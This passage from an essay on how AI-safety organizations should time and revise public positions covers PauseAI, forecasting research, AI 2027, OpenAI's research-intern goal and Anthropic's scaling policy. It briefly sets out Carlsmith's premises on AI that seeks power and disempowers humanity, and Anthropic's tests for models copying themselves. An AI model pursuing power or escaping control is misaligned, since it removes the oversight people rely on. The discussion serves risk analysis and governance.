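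Some evidence could satisfy this demand, since the pause would end once people knew how to build the systems safely. But the proposal does not specify what evidence would be enough, and PauseAI warns against relying entirely on tests of the models. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty with a clearer trigger, under which countries would pause when AI safety institutes decide that the risks have become unacceptable. Supporters of that treaty can accept an institute's finding that a model is safe enough without giving up their position. An organization that has demanded an immediate pause would have to explain why it no longer wants one.

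da Rui and Fournes are aware of this problem. They call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and write that they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged. They also argue that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. Both statements are reasonable, but they are hard to act on together. If the leaders found a better policy, they would have to persuade thousands of supporters in more than 15 countries, many of whom joined because they wanted a pause. When Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quoted marchers at a demonstration by PauseAI's British branch, they were making the demand in their own words. The leaders can rewrite a web page, but they cannot retract what the marchers said.

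Everyone, including its opponents, would notice a reversal by such a group, so R is much larger than it is for an institute with many policies. If we raise R from 10 to 60 in the first example and keep the other values the same, the loss from announcing rises from 7.8 to 16.8. d is probably higher too, because the people who work for the group chose it for its demand. Announcing may still be worthwhile. Bricmont wanted evidence of public support, and hundreds of people marching for a clear demand provide more of that than a detailed policy paper does.

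A campaign group can keep some of its freedom by defining itself by its goal instead of its demand. PauseAI's stated goal is that nobody should build superintelligent systems until people know how to control them, which many policies could serve. A group can also leave the details of its demand open. da Rui and Fournes describe the demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", a phrase that could still apply if the GPT-4 threshold changed. A new group has the most freedom because it hasn't yet chosen its name.

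### Warning before certainty

The case for speaking early is strongest when an organization sees a danger that others do not. Suppose an engineer finds cracks in a busy bridge and puts the chance of a collapse this year at 5 percent. She should not wait until she is sure. If a collapse would do a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, and her warning would certainly prevent it, she should warn officials whenever the chance is above about 1 percent. If officials heed only one warning in ten, the threshold rises to only about 9 percent.

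Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in remarks that thezvi reproduces, applied the bridge comparison to *Pacing the Frontier*. He said experts were divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he argued, officials would close it at once. He thought it was negligent to begin such a statement with AI's benefits, and he wanted the signers to say plainly that society may need the option to stop.

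Employees of AI companies have another reason to speak. The signers of the 2024 letter argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public. If they keep quiet until they are certain, there may be nobody else with the information to raise the alarm. Their leverage may also decline over time, as thezvi expects.

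Preparation also takes time. Dawn Song of Meta, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, argued that nobody can reliably build the necessary capabilities during a crisis. Da Rui and Fournes make the same point about political movements, which can use a sudden wave of public concern only if they already exist when it arrives. An institute that waits for certainty may become certain only after the accident it wanted to prevent. Meanwhile, companies that oppose a law will lobby against it before the evidence is complete.

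These arguments are persuasive for warnings but less so for remedies, which are what most policy positions recommend. The engineer should report the cracks today, but she doesn't have to decide today whether the city should repair the bridge or replace it with a tunnel. Similarly, an institute that learns that a model can break into bank networks has a strong reason to publish that finding quickly, along with how sure it is. It has a weaker reason to announce on the same day that governments should license training runs, because licences could be the wrong answer to a real danger.

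Soares could reply that closing the bridge is itself a remedy, and that people may die while the engineers compare designs. That is right when the first step is obvious, does little harm and is easy to undo, as when a city closes a bridge it can reopen within days. People who accept that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether a pause meets these conditions, because it would need cooperation between rival governments, and a badly designed one might leave the least careful developers in the lead. An institute that is confident on these points has a good case for calling for a pause now. If it is confident only about the danger, it can warn people without recommending a pause.

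An organization can also announce when it will take a position. The director could publish the institute's findings on dangerous models this week, say that it will take a position on licences by 1 September, and invite evidence for and against them before then. Allies would know when to expect an answer, legislators would have the findings, and critics could challenge the reasoning while the institute can still change its conclusion without reversing a public position. This works only if the legislature's timetable allows it and the director doesn't reveal which way she is leaning in the meantime.

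## Publishing predictions that can be revised

While the director waits until September to take a position on licences, she can publish a forecast. Unlike her support for licences, a forecast can be revised in small steps. She might put the chance that criminals use an AI model to shut down a large bank by the end of 2027 at 30 percent, and promise to review the figure every quarter. If she raises it to 35 percent in the spring, nobody can fairly accuse her of reversing her position, because she told readers to expect changes.

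In the earlier model of when to announce, publishing predictions that can be revised keeps the penalty for a public reversal close to zero. A forecaster who expects to revise may also be less defensive, because she has less of a position to protect, but nobody has measured that.

This advantage depends on giving a number and a date. A director who writes that AI "could soon" threaten banks never has to revise her prediction, because no event would contradict it. People who give numbers can also resist the evidence, as Tetlock found in a twenty-year study of political experts.

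### How experts defended failed forecasts

Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He placed experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, to foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticize their own. LeCompte writes in a review of the same title that foxes forecast more accurately over both short and long periods.

Tetlock also checked how far experts changed their minds when events proved them wrong, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, as his standard. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers imagine American officials who believe that China's aims are defensive, and then see its navy claim islands more aggressively than they expected. Suppose one official was 90 percent sure of her theory, and thought such claims had a 20 percent chance of happening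 if it was right and a 60 percent chance if it was wrong. Before the event, she gave an 18 percent chance (0.9 × 0.2) to her theory being right and China making the claims, and a 6 percent chance (0.1 × 0.6) to her theory being wrong and China making them. Once China makes the claims, her confidence should fall to 18/24, or 75 percent.

LeCompte reports that foxes moved about the same share of the distance that the theorem required whether events went against them (59 percent) or their way (60 percent). Hedgehogs moved only 19 percent of the distance when events went against them, but 80 percent when events went their way. In this example, a fox would drop to about 81 percent after events went against them, and a hedgehog to about 87 percent.

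One likely reason, which Collins points to in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, is that few experts spontaneously considered how probable an event would be if their view of the world was wrong. Without that second probability, 60 percent in the example, an analyst can't work out how far to revise her view, and almost any surprise can seem compatible with her theory.

Tetlock listed seven defences that experts used when their forecasts failed. The table applies each one to an invented forecast that an AI-assisted attack would shut down a large bank in 2027.

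| Defence | What the forecaster might say in 2028 |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "One bank's app went down for an hour, and that should count." |
| An outside shock intervened | "The police happened to arrest the main gang in March." |
| It was a close call | "They got into the network, and an engineer spotted them by luck." |
| Right, but wrong on timing | "It will happen in 2029." |
| The world is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast crime." |
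| It was the right mistake | "At least the banks prepared." |
| It was bad luck | "A 70 percent forecast fails three times in ten." |

Any of these can be true, but experts applied them unevenly, accepting near misses from themselves and not from their rivals. When Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, hedgehogs caught up with foxes only if the credit was implausibly large. Experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they were, and other people's as less accurate. Publishing a dated number lets readers check what a forecaster predicted, even if the forecaster sincerely misremembers it.

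LeCompte also reports that experts who appeared more in the media tended to be more overconfident. This may be because journalists prefer confident people, but an institute that rewards staff for press coverage of their forecasts would select for the same trait.

The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in an online debate. Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), that the book or a later symposium had already considered each of his defences. One defence is that hedgehogs make bold predictions, which are worth more when they come true. According to LeCompte, no reasonable amount of extra credit for bold successes made up for how often the bold predictions failed.

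### Scoring forecasters on accuracy

Chang and colleagues studied what happens when forecasters know how they will be scored. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people answered up to 137 questions about world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. All took a 90-minute course on forecasting, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to three kinds of accountability. Some were accountable only for accuracy. Others were accountable only for their method, which the researchers scored partly from habits such as updating often and partly from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. A hybrid group was accountable equally for both.

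The measure of accuracy was the Brier score. For each possible answer, the scorer squares the gap between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not), then adds the squares. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Someone who gives 75 percent to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125.

Chang and colleagues used a scoring method that rewarded prompt revision, whereas politicians are penalized for changing their minds. They scored every forecast on each day that its question was open and averaged the daily scores, with lower scores being better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70 percent to an event that will not happen, on a question that stays open for 30 days. After ten days she reads news that should lower her estimate to 20 percent. She scores 0.98 a day at 70 percent and 0.08 a day at 20 percent. If she revises at once, she averages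 0.38. If she waits another ten days, she averages 0.68, and if she never revises, she averages 0.98.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Readings of their written reasons that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group held accountable for accuracy widened its lead over the group held accountable for method as the months passed. The gap was smaller among individual forecasters. Those accountable for method did slightly worse than those accountable for accuracy on the Brier score and no worse on a second measure, while the hybrid group did about as well as the accuracy group.

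This seems to contradict Lerner and Tetlock's advice that an audience should care more about how people reached an answer than about the answer itself. But most of the earlier experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers, while Chang and colleagues' forecasters faced uncertain questions and learned the results about three times a month. They had time to find out which of their habits worked, and those who were accountable only for their method had less reason to look beyond the approved habits.

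People held accountable for their method wrote more persuasive reasons. When readers changed their forecasts after reading someone's reasons, about 85 percent of the changes were improvements, whichever group had written the reasons. An organization whose staff learn from each other's reports therefore benefits somewhat from judging method as well.

Having nobody to answer to may be worse than either kind of accountability. A separate group that received no feedback scored 0.411, while a comparison group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.282 (lower is better). Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups were not well matched, so the true gap may be smaller.

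An AI safety institute can use accuracy scores only for questions that resolve soon, such as how well next year's models will do on a named test. For a forecast about 2070, it can ask critics to question the reasoning, and it can score the nearer forecasts that the distant one depends on.

### Frequent, small revisions

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, examined over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from four years of such tournaments. They measured separately how often people updated, how far they moved each time, and how often they restated their previous figure. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended to make rare, large changes or to confirm their first judgement.

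Frequent updaters also tended to know more about the topics, read more and be more open-minded, so their small steps could be a sign of skill rather than a cause of it. Some of the researchers describe a partial test in Scientific American. They gave one hour of training to about half of their forecasters, chosen at random. Those forecasters then revised in smaller and more frequent steps and were more accurate than the rest. The training may have helped them in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the small steps.

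Some forecasts need revising just because time has passed. Suppose the director gives a 20 percent chance that an attack will shut down a bank within a year, and thinks it is equally likely to come at any time. The chance of no attack in a year is 0.8, so the chance of none in half a year is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. If six months pass without an attack, she should lower her forecast for the rest of the year to about 11 percent. A web page that still gives 20 percent is then out of date. She will catch this if she has set a date to review the page, but probably not if she waits for news.

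### Objections to scoring, and the replies

Tetlock and Mellers report seven objections to scoring forecasts in their chapter for the National Academies. Arbitrary deadlines and warnings that prevent the harm they describe came up earlier. The other five also apply to forecasts about AI:

- A forecast can make itself come true. A government that expects a rival to race towards powerful AI may speed up its own programme, and so start the race.
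- An unforeseeable shock can make a sound analysis look wrong.
- A shock can equally make a far-fetched theory look right.
- Nobody can check a forecast about the effects of a policy that the government never adopts.
- Overestimating a danger may be the better mistake if underestimating it would cost far more.

Supporters of scoring accept that accuracy is hard to measure, but argue that rough measures with known flaws are far better than none. Although shocks can spoil any single forecast, over a hundred forecasts they should help and hurt different forecasters about equally, unless some understand the risk of shocks better than others. For an untested policy such as a licensing law, an institute could publish one forecast of what happens if the legislature passes it and another of what happens if it doesn't, then score the forecast whose condition comes true. It still wouldn't learn what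 would have happened under the other choice.

Forecasters who deliberately exaggerate a danger do worse on the Brier score, where lower is better. If the director believes the chance of an attack is 30 percent but publishes 60 percent to alarm the banks, she should expect a score of 0.60, compared with 0.42 if she published what she believed. Tetlock and Mellers want forecasters to report their honest probability and let elected officials decide which error is worse. The engineer who saw cracks in the bridge can give her true figure and still urge officials to act.

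Officials at American intelligence agencies defended avoiding numbers by arguing that they would imply too much rigour and that words suit uncertain judgements better. Tetlock and Mellers reply that a reader can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten, and that an author who means so wide a range can state it. Vague wording also protects the author. Tetlock and Mellers made up a typical estimate in which North Korea will probably continue its threats, but its new leadership raises the possibility of sharp changes of policy. The author could claim success whether North Korea changed nothing, attacked Seoul or opened its economy.

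The officials' better argument was that many political events are unique, so there are no similar past cases from which to estimate a probability. Tetlock and Mellers concede that one event cannot refute a forecast unless the forecaster gave it 0 or 100 percent. They reply that a set of forecasts can still be well or badly calibrated, as in the 1987 personality test.

Checking calibration takes more forecasts than most institutes publish. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to each of 20 unrelated events, about 16 should happen, but anything from 13 to 19 would be unremarkable. An institute that publishes two forecasts a year would need a decade to make even this rough check. It can check its calibration sooner by also forecasting smaller things, such as how the next few models will score on tests it already follows.

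Tetlock and Mellers warn in the chapter that organizations can cheat at this. Managers may add easy questions to raise their average, or loosen the rules until a miss counts as "almost right". An institute could let outsiders choose some of its questions and settle any disputed results.

An organization that scores its predictions also takes a risk. Tetlock and Mellers admit that an agency might lose credibility by revealing its mistakes, or find that prediction markets forecast better than it does. They think the risk is worth taking, because even a tiny reduction in the chance of a disastrous decision would repay the cost. If a scoring system cost 10 million dollars and a mistaken war cost 2 trillion, the system would only have to lower the chance of such a war by five in a million to break even. A government would save that money itself, but an AI safety institute would be embarrassed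 by a poor record while most of the benefit of better forecasts went to other people, so its funders may have to reward it for keeping score at all.

### Forecasters who disagreed about extinction

Tetlock and Mellers recommend adversarial collaboration, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed for scientific disputes. Opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds, then look for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit Tetlock helped found, has tried something similar on the risk of human extinction.

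*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts spent the summer and early autumn making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups' forecasts.

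The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of closer discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end.

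This doesn't show that either group was being defensive. They exchanged arguments for eight weeks, but little new evidence emerged in that time about an event that might happen decades later. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer to agreement. Even the best question they found was likely to close only a small part of the gap.

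Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question was 1.91 and the experts' was 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible score. One question is too few to rank the groups, but both underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Both can ask whether the same mistake affects their views on extinction.

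### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* gave month-by-month detail, including figures that outsiders could check. When it came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, put the midpoint of his own forecast in 2028, but many readers remembered only the year in the title.

Tetlock's research, as LeCompte reports it, suggests that imagining a scenario makes people think it more likely, especially when the scenario is detailed or describes change. People who consider several detailed futures can give them probabilities that add up to well over 100 percent. Foxes, who generally forecast better than hedgehogs, were more prone to this. An organization that publishes a vivid scenario should therefore say next to it how likely it thinks the scenario is, because open-minded readers may overestimate it the most.

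In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on the measures they had put numbers on was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and that most of their other predictions were on track. At that pace, a milestone predicted for March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028.

"Right, but slower than we said" is close to the fourth defence in Tetlock's catalogue. Unlike the experts who used it, the authors put a figure on the delay and changed their forecasts of later events. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the mathematics behind their dates, and Eli Lifland, one of the authors, publicly accepted some of its points. At the end of that year the authors released a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than the old one had. In spring 2026 they moved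 their dates earlier.

Revisions in both directions are some evidence of responsiveness to new information, because someone only protecting the original forecast would have no reason to push the dates back by years. But the revisions were large compared with those of Atanasov and colleagues' best forecasters. Either the evidence about AI changed unusually fast, or the earlier versions were too confident.

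The authors graded their own predictions. They had fixed the numerical predictions in April 2025, but they decided later how to combine them and which of the vaguer predictions counted as on track. Anyone who disagrees can regrade the predictions, because the original text is still online. The authors kept publishing new estimates even though newspapers reported the later dates as a delay and critics could point to the title, the one part of the forecast that the authors can't update.

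### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable and pursue goals | 65% |
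| They have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. A critic could say exactly which ones she disagreed with. If she gave the third and fifth premises 60 percent each and accepted the rest, her answer would be about 12 percent.

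Carlsmith collected written reviews from outside researchers, whose overall estimates ranged from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his own estimate had risen to above 10 percent. AI systems also improved quickly in that period, so the reviews may not have caused the change. He didn't give new figures for the six premises, so readers couldn't see which had changed.

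Nobody can score this forecast for decades, so the reviewers judged its reasoning, which is process accountability. They could do this because Carlsmith had set out his premises. The revision seems to have done him little harm. He had called the numbers rough from the start, and he had no campaign or plan that depended on 5 percent.

He later argued in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that people who expect to be more worried once they see more powerful AI should be more worried already. Suppose an analyst puts the risk at 5 percent, but she thinks there is an even chance that next year's models will raise her estimate to 15 percent, and that otherwise it will stay at 5. Her estimate today should be 10 percent, the average of the two. If she waited for the new models before raising it, she would be ignoring something she already believes.

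### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet these goals. The announcement was a plan as well as a prediction, because OpenAI could put more staff and computing power into making it come true.

OpenAI said in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

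The 2025 announcement fixed the month but gave no test that an outsider could run. People would disagree about whether a system that needs help that often counts as an intern, since human interns need help too. OpenAI settled the question itself, and it had a lot to lose by admitting that it had missed a date its chief executive had announced publicly. Its verdict may be correct, but a company in its position would probably have been tempted to announce the same verdict if the result had been doubtful.

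OpenAI has time to treat its goal for March 2028 differently. It could publish the list of research tasks, the pass mark and the amount of human help it will allow, and ask an outside evaluator to run the test. If it later decided the date was too early, it could change the date and keep the same test, and readers would know what had changed.

### A forecast ready to publish

The director can check her forecast about banks against five items before she publishes it.

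1. **Quantity.** Tetlock and Mellers suggest imagining a clairvoyant who can see the future but can't ask what the forecaster meant. "AI causes a serious banking incident" fails this test. The director could write instead that an attack in which an AI model did most of the work will keep a bank with at least a million customers offline for 24 hours, according to a public report by a national cybersecurity agency.
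2. **Date.** She could choose 31 December 2027, and allow six months after that for agencies to publish their reports.
3. **Probability.** She gives 30 percent. If several authors disagree, they can list their separate figures beside the average, so that each of them can revise without negotiating with the others.
4. **Evidence that would move it.** She could say that she will go up to 45 percent if a publicly available model completes a named simulated attack on a bank by 30 June, and down to 15 percent if none does.
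5. **Next review.** She names the first working day of each quarter, and the colleague who will do the review if she is away.

She can test the fourth item with arithmetic. Her forecast of 30 percent is the average of 45 and 15, so it makes sense only if she thinks a model has an even chance of completing the simulated attack by June. If she privately thinks the chance is 80 percent, her forecast today should be 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 15, or 39 percent. A reviewer can ask for her estimate of that chance to find out whether she has already made up her mind about evidence she claims to be waiting for.

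When she changes the forecast, she should leave the old figures on the page, each with its date and a sentence on why she changed it. Anyone can then score every version in 2028.

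## Publishing a strategy or a conditional commitment

The director can lower her forecast about banks from 30 to 20 percent without letting anyone down, but she has less freedom to change the institute's strategy. Suppose she announces that for the next three years the institute will test every major AI model for its ability to break into banks, and will publish all the results. An engineer leaves a secure job to run the tests, two banks plan their defences around the results, and another institute drops a similar project. If the director loses interest after six months, all of them are worse off because they relied on her announcement.

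People rely on a promise because they expect the person who made it to follow through even when she would rather not. A promise is useful to them only if it is hard to drop, so anyone who makes one deliberately accepts some resistance to changing her mind.

People most want to break a promise when they are least able to judge their own reasons. A laboratory that promised to withhold dangerous models will have to decide whether to keep that promise when it has a finished model, waiting customers and a competitor about to release one. Its staff will think of arguments for releasing the model, and some may be good. If the laboratory gives way to every argument that sounds good, nobody can rely on its promises, but if it never gives way, it will sometimes do harm by keeping them.

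The director can ease this conflict by separating what other people rely on from her guesses. The banks need the results, and the engineer needs her salary for three years. Neither cares which simulated attacks the institute uses, and the best ones will probably change within months. So the director should commit to publishing the results and paying the engineer, but stay free to change the tests. She should also say which of her statements are promises. Otherwise people will argue about it later, as they have about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

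### What Anthropic fixed in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US system for handling dangerous germs, and put Anthropic's best model at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

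Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level they had reached. It would test for warning signs every three months and each time its effective computing power (which counts better training methods as well as more chips) grew fourfold. It would also plan its finances so it could afford a pause. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

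The board had to approve any change to the rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel that oversees the company. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. The one ground it described for loosening the rules substantially was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk.

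Anthropic advertised the pause as central to its policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In material for the UK's AI safety summit, it described the policy as a formal directive of its board and advised companies to delay training and products when they miss safety deadlines.

### Changes to the means, and one to the promise

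The table shows how the policy changed up to February 2026, according to the changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Main changes | Pledge not to proceed without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests chosen in advance with a reasoned case that a model is far enough from danger; allowed six months between some tests instead of three; added a threshold for models that speed up AI research | Kept |
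| 2.1, March 2025 | Added and split thresholds; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Kept |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Kept |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry; added regular risk reports and public safety goals | Dropped, except in limited circumstances |

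Most of the 2024 changes seem to reflect lessons about methods. Anthropic's list of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) records the company's own breaches from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that a three-month deadline led to rushed testing, and it lengthened the interval. The original figure was a guess about how often to test, though a critic could call the longer interval an excuse.

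The promise that Anthropic dropped in 2.1, to write the rules for level 4 before training a level 3 model, mattered more. It meant writing those rules while the company had no level 3 model to sell, which is close to the early scrutiny that Tetlock's research supports. Anthropic's reason for dropping it was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. That may be right, but the company could have kept a deadline for each separate threshold.

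Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same month that it put the level 3 protections into force. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks in question. The argument may be sound, but because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have accepted it if its defences against insiders had been ready.

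Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now recommended that every leading developer make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but wrote that it could not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It would still delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which it defined as those that could produce two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year. If it had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay until it could make the argument or lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that all its competitors with such models could make the argument, it would delay until it could too. Anthropic admitted that it would often lack the information to know whether either situation applied.

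In return, the company must now publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them, though it described the goals as "not hard commitments". If it relies heavily on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing the design when it announced the new version. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, and the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The announcement cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined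 the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

In the policy itself, Anthropic emphasized competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

The strength of this argument depends on how rivals respond. Suppose four companies each run models that add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe this year. If one company pauses, the total falls from about four points to about three, unless the pause makes the others more dangerous. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the rivals' average contribution by more than a third, to above 1.33 points each. That could happen if the rivals hired the paused company's researchers and no longer felt pressure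 to match its safeguards. The policy gives no estimate of this effect, though the case for dropping the pledge depends on it.

### Did the company learn, or did the promise give way?

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) presents the change as Anthropic learning from design flaws and correcting them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0, says he had pushed for the change since February 2025. He doesn't think today's AI systems pose a high risk of catastrophe, so on his account Anthropic changed the rule before having to break it.

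His account contains evidence that the old pledge worked in one area. Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and Karnofsky doubts that they would have done so without a public goal. But the higher levels required defences that he thought the company could build in time only by stopping development, perhaps for years. People could not plan towards them, so they either tried approaches that were unlikely to work or made ordinary improvements and hoped the deadline wouldn't arrive soon.

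Karnofsky also describes a drawback that bears directly on Tetlock's work. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed them, although he thinks the company made no unreasonable calls. People who will suffer from a finding have a reason to look for arguments against it, so a promise meant to make a company act on evidence can lead it to judge that evidence less accurately.

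The argument that Anthropic gave up the promise because of competition starts from the 2023 footnote, in which the company had already considered dangerous rivals and refused to treat them as an excuse. Rivals then became the main reason for the change. Karnofsky says that the weak prospects for regulation were not new. The change also removed a constraint that was about to become burdensome. Karnofsky reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that its latest model had crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold required a written argument about the risks, but more demanding thresholds came next.

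Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The 2023 text supports this only weakly, because the emergency it described was much more extreme than ordinary competition. The 2024 version gives it more support, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without comparable safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to read the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

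The two explanations can both be true, since a company can learn that a promise is too expensive when competition is what made it expensive. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

- Internal papers from early 2025 would show whether the first arguments for the change were about ambiguous tests and distorted assessments, or about falling behind.
- Later amendments would show whether the company also tightens its rules when that is costly. In April 2026 it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which does restrain management. But no amendment so far compares in cost with a pause.
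- Karnofsky wants the company to grade its public goals honestly. Anthropic reported in April that it had met two of them. Its response to a goal it misses will be more informative, especially if it replaces that goal with an easier one.
- The most useful test would come if competition eased. A company that gave up the pledge only because of its rivals would restore it once they accepted the same limits. If it had learned that fixed pauses distort its judgement, it would write a different rule, and if competition had been an excuse, it would find another reason.

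On the available evidence, learning explains the new reports and the more achievable goals fairly well. Competition explains why the general pledge to pause disappeared, since Anthropic gives it as the reason.

Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three times in the 29 months before version 3.0, and the changelog in the July 2026 edition lists four more amendments in the four and a half months after. Frequent small corrections are a good sign in a forecast, but they make it harder for outsiders to know what they can count on when the document is a promise.

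### MIRI's private research

An organization might find it easier to change course if it told the public less in the first place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried something like this. In November 2018, its executive director announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit (Soares, 2018).

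MIRI did this partly because it feared that insights into safe AI might also help people build dangerous AI. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares also thought that sharing half-confused ideas would do little to help outsiders, and that MIRI would progress faster without "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences".

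Tetlock's 1989 experiment supports only half of that last point. By removing the audience, MIRI had one less reason to be defensive, but also one less reason to criticize its own thinking.

The organization expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, and to reduce feedback from visitors and scientists elsewhere. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, as saying that the policy would at least generate data for the community about its consequences.

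In December 2020, MIRI said that this research had largely failed and that it was looking for other approaches. This was a public reversal, since Soares had written in 2018 that none of them expected the work to fail soon. He had also written that year that outreach was not MIRI's aim. In a strategy update in early 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and in 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

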